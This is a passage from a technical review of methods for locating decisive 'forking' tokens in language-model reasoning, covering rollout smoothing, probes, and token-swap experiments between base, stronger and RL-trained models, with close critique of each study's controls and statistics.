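Smoothing helps most when rollouts are scarce, but the larger estimated savings in rollouts are probably imprecise. If the estimates were exact, 30 smoothed rollouts would be equivalent to 219 ordinary ones, while 100 would be equivalent to only 160.

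Bigelow and colleagues report a saving of about 15 times within segments, and about 4 times without losing accuracy in identifying forking points. The smaller figure matters more when searching for decisive tokens, because those tokens lie at the boundaries between segments.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the method finds the forks, since most positions are far from one. When Bigelow and colleagues removed the segmentation stage and pooled across the whole trace, they kept 93–96% of the overall improvement, but the forks became blurred. In one DeepSeek trace, the error was 0.272 without segmentation and 0.009 with it.

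Testing fewer positions causes a similar problem. With 30 rollouts, testing every fourth token gave an error of 0.067 near forks, compared with 0.094 for every eighth token and 0.159 for every sixteenth. Spacing the tests even further apart hardly increased the error, because the method was already effectively missing the fork.

### When pooling hides a single token

The estimator kept the lasting drop in the example above, but it can easily miss a drop that lasts for only one position.

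If the success rate is instead 20% at one position in the middle and 60% at the other 19, isolating that position reduces C by only 6.4 and requires two change points. At a penalty of 5 each, these add 10, so the estimator keeps all 20 positions in one segment. If it pools them equally, it estimates a success rate of 58% at the middle position.

This is usually the right decision, because with 20 rollouts per position, noise can easily produce a dip like that somewhere in a long trace. But a real error that the model corrects immediately would look the same. More rollouts would distinguish the two. With 64 per position and the same observed rates, isolating the dip would reduce C by 20.4, enough to justify both change points.

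Smoothing also helped less near large forks. It improved accuracy around changes of at least 0.10 between neighbouring positions, made no difference at a threshold of 0.15, and was slightly less accurate than the raw estimates at 0.20. The last two results come from only 35 and 21 questions. Still, the measured drop at every cliff token was at least 0.18, so smoothing may not help much in measuring drops of that size, even if it makes them easier to locate.

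The pooled estimates also lack reliable error bars. The method's 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the two questions that Bigelow and colleagues used to develop it, and they recommend using only the estimates. So a detected change point, like any other flag, still needs new rollouts to confirm it.

### Estimates without rollouts

A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, may eventually replace most of the rollouts. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained one to predict the answer shares at each token. They tested it on Llama-3.2-3B with ten multiple-choice algebra questions. The probe's error was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

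Some of that information is in the text itself. A probe that used a different model's activations (Gemma-2-2B's) on the same reasoning had an error of 0.19. The gap between 0.11 and 0.19 suggests that Llama's activations also carry information about where its own reasoning is heading.

But Zur and colleagues tested the probes on held-out token positions, not on new questions. If the answer shares barely change between forks, a probe can do well by predicting roughly the same shares at neighbouring positions. It might then fail at the few tokens where the shares change suddenly. The probes also need rollouts for training, so they would save computation only if one probe worked across many questions.

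## Correcting a weak model's tokens, with random and early positions as controls

A stronger model can also flag tokens without any rollouts, because one pass over a finished trace shows where it would have chosen a different token. Shen and colleagues use this to explain why base models, which are trained only to predict text, reason badly. They argue that a base model falls behind a reasoning model mainly at a few early tokens, where it commits to an approach, and that correcting those tokens restores most of the missing ability.

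The base model is Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The stronger model is Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, so it reasons at length before answering. Both use the same vocabulary, so their probabilities can be compared directly at every token.

### The disagreement score and the intervention

The disagreement score at a position is the cross-entropy between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

s = −Σ p_base(y) log p_strong(y)

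where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. The score is high when the base model favours tokens that the stronger model would rarely write. If the base model is certain of a token to which the stronger model gives 1%, the score is 4.6. If both are certain of the same token, it is zero.

However, cross-entropy reflects the base model's uncertainty as well as its disagreement with the stronger model. It is the sum of the base model's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' distributions are. If both models give 50% to each of the same two tokens, they agree completely, but the score is 0.69. The score is the same when the base model is certain of a token to which the stronger model gives 50%. Cross-entropy can therefore flag a token because the base model is uncertain, even where the stronger model would do no better.

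In the intervention, the base model writes a solution from the beginning while the stronger model computes its own probabilities. When the score passes a threshold and is also high relative to the average of the previous 64 tokens, the stronger model writes one token, and then the base model resumes. Shen and colleagues set the threshold on 500 GSM8K training problems so that 3% or 5% of tokens exceeded it. In the tests, the stronger model wrote about 4% or 13% of the tokens.

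The tests covered 400 problems from six mathematics benchmarks, with eight solutions per problem. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks.

| Set-up | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base alone | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (thinking) | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| Base model with about 4% of tokens from Qwen3-8B | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Base model with about 13% of tokens from Qwen3-8B | 52.4% | 80.0% |
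| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Shen and colleagues report that the 4% intervention recovers 91% of the pass@8 gap between the base model and Qwen3-0.6B in thinking mode, which is the same size but has reasoning training. The intervention recovers about half of the pass@8 gap and a quarter of the pass@1 gap to Qwen3-8B, the model that supplies the tokens.

In a 2,000-token solution, replacing 4% of the tokens means 80 replacements, and replacing 13% means 260. Because the stronger model makes them all in the same run, the results don't show how much any one of them mattered.

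### Why early tokens confound the test

To see where the models disagree, Shen and colleagues took the 1% of tokens with the highest scores in each base-model trace. These tokens were most common about 5% of the way through the trace. By 20%, they were hardly more common than if they were spread evenly.

This makes the intervention harder to interpret because, as in Shi and colleagues' replacement check, an early change has more text left to influence. Early replacements might therefore have large effects even if the disagreement score were meaningless.

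Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, call this the remaining-steps confound. They inserted mistakes into correct traces and let the model continue. Early mistakes led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, middle ones 27.4%, and late ones 22.5%. The amount of reasoning left explained only part of the difference.

A token's position can determine whether it helps or harms accuracy. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, inserted the word "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs written by Olmo-3-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI. Inserting it in the first or second paragraph raised accuracy on MATH500 from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it in any of the next four lowered accuracy to 23–30%.

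Some of the early concentration may also come from how the base model fails. In one trace that Shen and colleagues print, it gives a wrong answer and then repeats its solution indefinitely. They capped each trace at 16,384 tokens. If the first solution takes 800 tokens and repetition fills the rest, that solution ends about 5% of the way through the trace. Repeated text is easy to predict, so both models would probably agree on most of it. Excluding traces that loop would show how much this matters.

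### Random and early-only controls

Shen and colleagues ran two controls in which Qwen3-8B also supplied tokens, without using the disagreement score. In the random control, it wrote tokens at positions drawn uniformly from the whole solution. In the early-only control, it wrote the opening and the base model finished alone. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@8.

| Share of tokens from Qwen3-8B | Random | Early-only | Guided by disagreement |
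|---|---|---|---|
| About 4% | | | 29.1% / 61.4% |
| 10% | 17.7% / 42.0% | 20.9% / 44.1% | |
| About 13% | | | 52.4% / 80.0% |
| 15% | 20.1% / 46.0% | 20.9% / 49.9% | |
| 20% | 21.4% / 50.0% | 23.3% / 53.4% | |
| 25% | 26.4% / 55.2% | 25.7% / 58.4% | |

The paper emphasises that guided intervention with 4% of tokens beats both controls with 25%, but the margins are small. In pass@8, guided intervention leads the random control by 6.2 points and the early-only control by 3.0. With 400 problems divided among six benchmarks, the standard error of such a difference is about 3.4 points if the arms are independent, so the lead over the early-only control could easily be chance.

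The comparison at similar budgets is much stronger. Guided intervention on 13% of tokens scores about 30 points higher on both measures than either control does on 15%, a gap far too large to be noise.

The random control rules out the possibility that a stronger model's tokens help equally at every position. But it is weak, because both models would choose the same token at most positions anyway. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters on the larger model's traces. On mathematics problems, the models' top choices differed at only 6.8% of tokens, and the difference meaningfully changed the reasoning at only 2.8% of all tokens.

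If the Qwen models differed as rarely as Fu and colleagues' pair, handing over a random 25% of tokens would change fewer than 2% of tokens. The guided arm could change up to 4%, so it may have made more changes despite handing over fewer tokens. This is only a rough guide, because a base model and a reasoning model may well differ more often than that pair. A stricter control would choose at random among the positions where the two models prefer different tokens.

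The early-only control shows that a good start is not enough. Even when Qwen3-8B wrote an opening a quarter as long as its own solution, the base model reached the right answer only 25.7% of the time.

But the early-only control doesn't fully remove the position confound, because it replaces one continuous block, while guided intervention replaces scattered tokens and can keep helping until the end. In one guided solution, Qwen3-8B inserts a late "Wait" that starts another check of the answer. The two shares also have different denominators: the early-only share is a fraction of Qwen3-8B's solution, and the guided share is a fraction of the text that both models produce. The position-matched control suggested for the paraphrase method would be a closer match here too.

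### Choosing positions by uncertainty alone

Shen and colleagues also tried choosing positions by the base model's entropy, running the stronger model only when it had to generate a token. They present this as an alternative that uses less compute, but it also scored higher than choosing by KL divergence, which excludes the base model's entropy. With about 8% of tokens from Qwen3-8B, choosing by entropy reached 65.8% pass@1 and 87.2% pass@8. Choosing by KL divergence reached 55.4% and 74.6% with about the same share.

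This is close to a comparison that Shi and colleagues didn't make, between uncertain tokens and the ones flagged by paraphrasing. Uncertain tokens worked better here than those with the greatest disagreement. The disagreement score may therefore work largely because it is high where the base model is unsure.

The evidence that these are planning tokens is also weaker than the headline figure suggests. Shen and colleagues identified planning tokens using a list of words such as "first", "so", "let" and "wait". Among tokens they could classify as planning or calculation, these words made up 33.3% of those Qwen3-8B inserted, compared with 1.9% of those in ordinary base-model traces. But Qwen3-8B may use these words more often everywhere. A fairer comparison uses only the base model's own traces, where planning words made up 14.1% of the tokens with the highest disagreement, still more than seven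 times the usual share.

### What a stronger model's token brings with it

Both controls change which tokens are replaced, but Qwen3-8B supplies the replacements in every arm. Its tokens can carry information that the base model lacks, so better results don't show that the base model's own alternatives would have worked.

Suppose a solution involves ten choices between two plausible steps, and the base model picks the right one half the time. It will get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. If a stronger model makes those ten choices correctly, the base model can succeed every time. The base model could already produce each correct step, but it needed the stronger model to choose which one to take.

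The results on AIME 2025 suggest that this happened. The base model alone failed in all 240 attempts at the 30 problems. When Qwen3-8B supplied 13% of the tokens, the base model solved 17 of the problems at least once in eight attempts.

With the intervention, the base model solved 152 of the 212 problems across all six benchmarks that it had previously failed eight times, and failed only three that it had previously solved. On the easier problems, some of these gains may come from making the base model more reliable, since a model that solves a problem 20% of the time still has a 17% chance of failing it eight times in a row.

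Partial traces from a stronger model can carry useful information. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave weaker models the beginnings of stronger models' traces and let them continue. In 88% of the cases where this led to a correct answer on AIME problems, the first success came before the answer had appeared in the supplied text. On problems the weaker model couldn't solve alone, the help was split almost evenly between suggesting an approach and supplying part of the derivation. These passages were long, however, and a single token carries much less information.

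*TISD* (2026) takes failed programs and finds the token in each program where a better-informed teacher model disagrees most with the model that wrote it. Inserting the teacher's preferred token and changing nothing else repaired at most 1.7% of the failures. Letting the teacher write the rest of the program repaired 7.9% to 13.3%, but that brings in far more of the teacher's knowledge. Letting the original model continue from the new token would be a better test of whether the original token caused the failure.

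Still, a token can help without carrying any information about the problem. Wang and colleagues made Olmo-3-7B start every solution with a paragraph break and "Okay", which raised its pass@1 on MATH500 from 42% to 78%. The opening was the same for every problem, so it couldn't have revealed how to solve any of them. The model could already solve 94.0% of the problems within 16 attempts (pass@16), and the opening raised that only to 95.4%. Ten openings with randomly chosen tokens gave a pass@1 between 27% and 47%, so the choice of tokens mattered.

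Such an opening probably doesn't explain most of Shen and colleagues' gains, because the early-only control would have included it. But later words such as "Wait" might also prompt the base model to use abilities it already has.

When a weaker model supplies the replacement tokens, its own knowledge is less likely to explain the improvement. In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a small instruction-trained model wrote words where a larger base model was uncertain, about 10% of the tokens. Llama-2-70B alone solved 10.0% of GSM8K problems, its 7-billion-parameter helper alone solved 25.5%, and together they solved 46.2%. The pair did much better than the helper alone, so the helper couldn't have supplied all of that ability.

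### The Llama replication

Shen and colleagues repeated the intervention with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it trained for reasoning, as the guide. When the guide supplied about 20% of the tokens, pass@8 rose from 21.2% to 76.1%. The guide alone scored 81.4%, so the intervention closed about 91% of the gap between the two models.

This figure matches the 91% for Qwen only by coincidence, because here the gap is measured to the guide itself. By the same measure, Qwen recovered about 50% of the gap with 4% of tokens corrected, while Llama recovered only 21% with 3%. The replication therefore supports the general effect, but correcting a small share of tokens helped Llama much less. The random and early-only controls were run only on Qwen3-0.6B, so they don't show how much the choice of positions mattered for Llama.

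Llama also seems harder to prompt into reasoning with a fixed phrase. With four worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B solved 18.7% of MATH500 problems, and every opening phrase Wang and colleagues tried lowered that figure. The guide's tokens probably helped Llama because they were specific to each problem, which makes it harder to rule out that they supplied knowledge Llama lacked.

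## Swapping tokens between a model before and after reinforcement learning

Shen and colleagues took tokens from a model with more knowledge than the base model. The same model before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards makes a closer pair. In this method, the model writes many solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the token choices in correct solutions more likely. At most positions, the most likely token is the same before and after training, so swapping the few that differ tests whether they account for the gain in accuracy.

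Four papers reported such tests in 2026, two of them from the same team at Alibaba. Most of the swaps involve dozens or hundreds of tokens at a time, so they test whole sets of flagged tokens.

### Swapping in both directions

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with two versions that had gone through different training recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. DAPO lets the model move further from its starting point and brings larger gains. At each position, they measured the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, p and q:

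JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2

The divergence is zero when the two models' next-token probabilities are identical and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when no token is possible under both models. It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

In a forward swap, the base model writes the solution, but the trained model draws the token wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold. A reverse swap exchanges the roles. Suppose the base model gives "So" 60% and "Wait" 40% at some position, while the trained model gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.15, which exceeds the thresholds used in these experiments (0.03 to 0.1), so the other model would draw this token.

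The table gives the average number of tokens per solution that the swaps changed by the time accuracy reached the other model's level.

| Training and benchmark | Direction | Tokens changed | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
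| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | Over 14% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | Under 4% |

The forward swap tests whether these tokens are sufficient to produce the gain when the base model writes everything else. The reverse swap tests whether they are necessary for the trained model to keep its gain. Neither result implies the other. The base model might benefit from the trained model's tokens even if the trained model could manage without them, for example by correcting itself later.

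The reverse result may also have occurred because any token the trained model would not have generated can derail a solution at a sensitive position, whichever model the token comes from. Accuracy could then fall below the base model's level, as it did on AIME 2025 (under 4%, against 5.3%), although a gap that small on 30 problems could easily be chance. A suitable control would insert the trained model's second-most-likely tokens at the same positions. If those did as much damage, the reverse swap would mainly show that the positions are fragile. Meng and colleagues report no control for the reverse direction.

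They also limited the number of swaps, letting the main model finish alone once it reached the limit. Accuracy changed gradually as the limit rose, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on one decisive token that all the solutions share. The curve can't show which swaps matter most, because a limit of ten always keeps the ten earliest swaps, and early changes have more text left to influence.

### Random swaps are a smaller dose of the same treatment

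In the forward direction, Meng and colleagues did run a random control, for DAPO on AIME 2024. When the trained model chose tokens at random positions instead of the most divergent ones, accuracy rose much more slowly. They take this as evidence that the choice of positions matters.

The choice of which tokens to swap does matter, but random swaps are a weak control here. The accuracy plot counts all swaps, including those where both models drew the same token. About 280 of the 410 targeted swaps changed the token. If the two models' draws differed only at the targeted positions, a random swap would change the token about 8% of the time, so 410 random swaps would change only about 32 tokens.

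In practice, random swaps would change more tokens than that, because two draws at an uncertain position can differ even when the models agree. But where the models agree, drawing from the trained model is equivalent to drawing again from the base model, so only the few random swaps that land on a divergent position can have a systematic effect. The random arm is therefore like the targeted arm with far fewer effective swaps, and it would be surprising if it did as well.

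A stricter control would change 280 tokens at positions where the two models agree but the base model is as uncertain as it is at the targeted positions. The control swaps should also occur at similar points in the solution to the targeted swaps, since the models diverge most near the start. The early-only control described in the previous section partly addressed the position problem.

### Comparing flags at the same swap rate

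Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, used forward swaps to compare several ways of flagging tokens. They adjusted each method's threshold to compare them all at the same share of swapped tokens, and included an arm that swapped tokens at random. They tested three pairs of models on AIME 2024, with 32 solutions per problem.

Two of their flags, the base model's entropy and the KL divergence between the models, depend only on the position. A third also depends on the token y that the base model has just drawn:

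Δ log p = log p_trained(y) − log p_base(y)

A strongly negative value means training has made this token less likely, and the rule then replaces the token with one sampled from the trained model.

This signed measure needed the fewest swaps to approach the trained model's accuracy on all three pairs. For the DAPO model, swapping 8.8% of tokens gave 52.0% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for the trained model. For UniReason, a 14-billion-parameter model, swapping 5.4% gave 53.7%, compared with 54.6%. Divergence needed more swaps, and entropy needed even more. Across these methods, the share of tokens swapped ranged from 5% to 30%. Random swaps improved accuracy much more slowly.

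Part of the signed measure's advantage comes from how it counts swaps. In the earlier "So" and "Wait" example, we can suppose the base model reaches that position 100 times.

| Rule | Swaps | Tokens changed | Final number of "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Divergence | 100 | 58 | 90 |
| Signed measure | 60 | 54 | 94 |

The divergence rule swaps every time, including the 40 times that the base model has written "Wait". In four of those cases it replaces "Wait" with "So". The signed rule swaps only the 60 times that the base model has written "So". It changes the token nearly as often with 40% fewer swaps, and ends up with "Wait" slightly more often than the trained model would by itself.

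Equal swap rates therefore don't mean equal numbers of changed tokens. Meng and colleagues used a divergence rule and needed swaps at 11.9% of positions for DAPO, but only 7.8% of tokens changed. That is close to the signed measure's 8.8%, although the two experiments used different length limits and the trained model's accuracy differed between them (44.8% and 52.6%). Plotting accuracy against changed tokens would show how much better the signed measure is at finding the tokens that affect accuracy.

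The comparison between entropy and divergence doesn't have this problem, because both rules choose a position without seeing the drawn token. Divergence worked better here, whereas entropy worked better in Shen and colleagues' experiments. The model that supplies the tokens may explain the difference. Their guide was a much stronger model, which could probably supply a better token almost anywhere the base model had high entropy. A trained version of the same model often chooses the same token as its base even at high-entropy positions, and swapping there changes nothing.

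Huang and colleagues also found that on a few individual problems, a small number of swaps lowered accuracy, which recovered once the trained model supplied more tokens. They suggest that the first swaps led the base model into text it couldn't continue coherently. So a token can be a good choice for the trained model and still lower the base model's accuracy, and a test that swaps only one token could miss that token's value.

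### When full recovery is guaranteed

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested four pairs of base and trained models on the MATH-500 problems. They had the base model solve each problem, but wherever the trained model preferred a different token, they inserted that token. This changed only 1.0% to 4.1% of tokens, yet accuracy exactly matched the trained model's on every pair. They conclude that the trained model's whole advantage comes from this small set of choices.

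However, exact recovery was inevitable in this experiment because both models decoded greedily, always taking the most likely token. Suppose the mixed text has matched the trained model's own solution up to some position. If both models rank the same token first, the base model generates it. Otherwise, the experimenter inserts the trained model's top token. Either way, the next token is the one the trained model would have generated, so the texts still match. Since they start from the same question, they match all the way to the final answer.

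Replacing every token on which one model differs from another would reproduce the second model's output. This would happen with any two models that share a vocabulary, even if they disagreed on every second token and most of the replacements were trivial.

The guarantee requires replacing every disagreement. Akgül and colleagues describe the replaced positions as those where the trained model's choice was among the base model's top five tokens. They state that no disagreements fell outside this group, but in their table such disagreements make up 0.01% to 0.12% of tokens. At the 0.12% rate, replacing only the top-five positions would leave at least one disagreement in almost half of 500-token solutions. The exact match on all four pairs suggests that they replaced these disagreements too.

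The experiment shows how rarely the models disagree, but not which disagreements matter or whether most of them do. Replacing a random half of the tokens on which they disagree would be more informative, because the texts could then differ and the accuracy would be a real measurement.

Akgül and colleagues avoided this problem in another arm by inserting the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, whether or not the models disagreed. Disagreements at more confident positions stayed uncorrected, so full recovery wasn't guaranteed. Accuracy still matched the trained model's on one pair of models, came close on another and improved substantially on the other two, with the trained model supplying 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. This is good evidence that most of the useful disagreements occur where the base model is uncertain. It doesn't show that uncertainty alone is enough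 to correct a solution, because the trained model still chose the inserted tokens.

Sampling weakens the guarantee without removing it entirely. For a KL version of their swapping rule, Meng and colleagues prove that

KL(mixed text ‖ trained model's text) ≤ ε × N

where ε is the threshold and N is the average number of tokens that the base model still draws. As the threshold approaches zero, the mixed text becomes statistically identical to the trained model's. Some threshold must therefore recover the full accuracy, and the finding is how few swaps that takes.

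The bound is too loose to guarantee anything at the thresholds used in the experiments. The bound for JS divergence, which has a similar form, comes to 27 with a threshold of 0.03 and roughly 900 tokens left to the base model, but JS divergence can never exceed 0.69. The forward result therefore doesn't follow from the bound and had to be measured. A high recovery was still likely, because the rule uses the base model's tokens only at positions where the two models nearly agree.

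### A random substitute can do harm

Akgül and colleagues also ran a control to test whether the choice of token mattered. At each disagreement, they inserted a random alternative from the base model's 20 most likely tokens instead of the trained model's choice. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse.

They take this as evidence that the particular token matters, and not only whether the token is changed. But the control would probably have failed even at unimportant positions. Where a model gives "So" and "Wait" similar probabilities, its tenth or fifteenth most likely token may be a stray symbol or a word that doesn't fit the sentence. A uniform draw is as likely to pick that token as the second most likely one.

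The damage also accumulates. A 500-token solution with disagreements at 2% of positions receives ten substitutions. If each one has a 10% chance of ruining the solution and none ever helps, only 35% of solutions remain intact, and a base model's accuracy drops from 60% to 21%. With disagreements at 4% of positions, only 12% of solutions remain intact. The trained model's tokens would beat this control by a wide margin even if they did not help.

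The trained model's choices, by contrast, are nearly always sensible. Their average rank in the base model's list was between 2.14 and 2.39, depending on the pair. Where the two models disagree, the rank is at least 2, because rank 1 is the base model's own choice. An average of 2.14 means at least 86% of the inserted tokens were the base model's second choice, since any other token would have a rank of at least 3. For the pair with an average of 2.39, the share is at least 61%. A random draw from the 19 alternatives picks the second choice about 5% of the time.

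This suggests a much stronger control, which would always insert the base model's second choice where the two models disagree. That token would usually be the one the trained model prefers, so the control might recover much of the gain. If it did, the trained model's main contribution would be determining where to depart from the base model's first choice, since the base model's own ranking would already supply the replacement.

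Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, made a similar comparison on a small set of very hard problems. The trained model's tokens led to 3 correct answers in 480 attempts, and random candidates from the base model led to none. If both kinds of token worked equally well, all three correct answers would come from the same kind a quarter of the time by chance. Zhang and colleagues treat the result as qualitative.

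### Separating the opening from later choices

Their main experiment splits the gain more finely than the other three papers do. It uses Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained themselves, with 16 solutions to each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Full replacement uses the trained model's greedy token wherever the two models' top choices differ, which happens at about 4% of positions. Everywhere else, the base model samples as usual, unlike in the greedy experiment.

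Every solution under full replacement began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, so Zhang and colleagues could add the components one at a time.

| Set-up | pass@1 | Gain over the row above | What the row adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | | |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 3.23 | One fixed opening word |
| The same, with the base model's greedy token at disagreements | 14.74% | 1.51 | No random draw at those positions |
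| The same, with the trained model's greedy token at disagreements (full replacement) | 18.44% | 3.70 | The trained model's choice of token |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 0.88 | The trained model's own sampling throughout |

Full replacement recovers 90.5% of the training gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. The opening word accounts for 35% of the gain, and the later tokens account for another 56%. These shares depend on the order in which the components are added, and Zhang and colleagues warn against reading them as independent contributions. The later tokens might help less without the opening word.

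A fixed "Alright" adds no information about the problem, and neither does the "Okay" that Wang and colleagues put in front of another base model's solutions. Any gain from "Alright" must therefore come from the base model's own abilities.

Format could explain part of the effect. "Alright" replaced "To" in 51.5% of solutions and "Assistant" in 42.8%. "Assistant" looks like a leftover from the chat format, so in many cases the base model may have been continuing the template instead of starting on the problem. Forcing "To" as the first word every time would show whether the effect is specific to "Alright" or whether any normal first word would produce it.

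The size of the effect is also uncertain. Starting with "Alright, I", which is closer to the trained model's usual opening, gave only 11.61%, or 17% of the gain instead of 35%. Repeated runs of the unmodified base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%, so a difference of one or two points between conditions could be run-to-run variation.

### What the greedy control isolates

When the models disagree on a token, full replacement both stops the base model from sampling at random and inserts the trained model's choice. The greedy control makes only the first change, inserting the base model's top choice instead.

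This is a much better control than a random substitute because the inserted token is always plausible. The control scored 1.5 points higher than the opening alone, and the trained model's tokens added another 3.7. Zhang and colleagues give an interval only for the combined gain of 5.2 points (3.1 to 7.6). If the separate steps have similar errors, the 3.7-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.5-point gain could be.

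Avoiding random draws plausibly helps a little. The base model solved 14 of the 120 problems (11.7%) in a single run with greedy decoding throughout, compared with an average of 10% with sampling.

The greedy control can itself make the base model worse, because at a disagreement it always picks a token that the trained model would not have preferred. In the earlier example, the base model would normally write "Wait" 40% of the time, or about a third of the time at the lower temperature used here, but under the greedy control it never does. If "Wait" is the better choice, this control does more harm than leaving the base model alone, and part of the 3.7-point gap comes from that harm. Avoiding random draws may therefore help by more than the measured 1.5 points.

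The control follows the same rule as full replacement but doesn't intervene at exactly the same positions. Once the two arms contain different tokens, their texts diverge and the later disagreements differ. Intervening at identical positions would require restarting both arms from the same prefix, as Ko and colleagues did with cliff tokens.

### The same word in other places

The trained model also uses "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 for the base model. To test whether this higher frequency explains the later gains, Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" at positions chosen by fixed rules instead of by the trained model.

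Every rule for inserting "Wait" lowered accuracy. Putting it in place of certain section headings reduced accuracy from 10.00% to 4.48%. Inserting it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens gave 6.25%, and adding it after an "Alright" opening gave 0.26%. Under full replacement, solutions contained "Wait" as often as the trained model's did, and accuracy nearly doubled. How often the word appears doesn't explain that improvement.

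These rules have the same weakness as the random substitute, because a forced "Wait" can interrupt reasoning that was going well. Their results show that inserting the word carelessly is harmful, but not that the trained model's positions are the right ones. A better test would keep the trained model's "Wait" tokens, leave out its other replacements and compare the result with placing the same number of "Wait" tokens elsewhere.

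Zhang and colleagues also point out that all 282 solutions with six or more insertions were wrong under the top-five rule. This is weak evidence about the harm per insertion, because the insertions may be partly a symptom of failure. A model that is already going wrong probably ranks "Wait" highly more often.

The later gains may also come from longer solutions. Solutions under full replacement averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 6,504 for the trained model and 3,248 for the base model. Longer solutions leave more room for checking and second attempts. The swapped tokens may help partly by making solutions longer, but because no arm held length constant, it is harder to attribute the gains to any particular token choice.

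### From hundreds of swaps to one

With 256 attempts per problem, mixing the two models through full replacement solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone and 61.6% for the base model alone. The 95% interval for the advantage over the trained model is 0.8 to 11.0 percentage points. The tokens sampled from the base model evidently kept some variety that training had reduced.

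Both models failed eight problems in all 16 attempts, but full replacement solved each of them at least once. Its success rate on those eight was 9.4% in the original attempts and 3.6% with 256 attempts. The drop reflects the same regression to the mean that affected cliff tokens, and Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion from these problems about what the trained model can do.

A typical solution contained about 250 replacements, many of which look trivial. In successful solutions to problems that the base model had never solved, three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, such as "maybe" for "perhaps". Pauses and openings like "Wait" and "Alright" made up about 2%. The replacements after the opening word accounted for 5.2 points, an average of about 0.02 each, so the opening word had roughly 150 times the effect of an average later replacement. The effects of later replacements probably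 vary widely too, but changing all the tokens together can't show which ones mattered.

In one AIME 2025 problem, "Wait" may have been a decisive token. The task was to count pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The solutions fall into two families, with 51 pairs in one and 67 in the other, and the mixed text added them to get 118. The base model's top choice for the next token was the start of a new section heading, while the trained model's was "Wait". After "Wait", the base model checked whether the families overlapped, found one pair in both and gave the correct answer, 117. On its own, the base model had failed this problem in all 16 attempts, twice with the answer 118.

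In another problem, about a rhombus on a hyperbola, a "Wait" appeared just after the model had made an unjustified assumption. The model questioned the assumption, as it should have, but then kept it and got the wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test separately whether the "Wait" before the overlap check was as decisive as it looks. The solution contained 83 other tokens from the trained model, and the heading might have led to the same check. One could measure how much "Wait" contributed by restarting the base model 64 times after it and 64 times after the heading, with no further tokens from the trained model.

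## Which replacement token to use

The section heading is only one of the tokens that the base model could have written instead of "Wait", and a different substitute might give a different result. The same problem arises with the debt question from Lin and colleagues, where the flagged word was "owed". Suppose the model had these options at that position (all figures are invented):

| Token | Probability | Success after it |
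|---|---|---|
| owed (flagged) | 0.60 | 0% |
| originally | 0.28 | 0% |
| paid | 0.10 | 60% |
| still | 0.02 | 90% |

After "originally", the model writes "owed $125", making the same mistake one word later. An experimenter who inserted this token, the second most likely, would see no recovery and might conclude that the trace was already bound to fail. Inserting "paid" would make "owed" seem very harmful, and inserting "still" would make it seem even more so.

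Masked replacement weights the three tokens by their probabilities, which gives an average of (0.28 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.90) / 0.40, or 19.5%. The average is low because 70% of the replacements lead back to the same mistake.

### Substitutes that keep the meaning

Synonyms also mislead methods that flag tokens by entropy. A model that hesitates between "company" and "company's" has high entropy at that position, but either choice usually leads to the same answer. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, use rollouts to discard such positions. Their task is to decide whether two numbers in financial documents refer to the same fact, so every answer is yes or no. The algorithm has four steps:

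1. The model answers greedily, and the algorithm picks the five positions with the highest entropy.
2. At each position, it inserts the three most likely alternatives to the original token, one at a time.
3. The model writes ten continuations after each alternative, at a temperature of 0.7.
4. The position counts as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations reach a different answer from the original.

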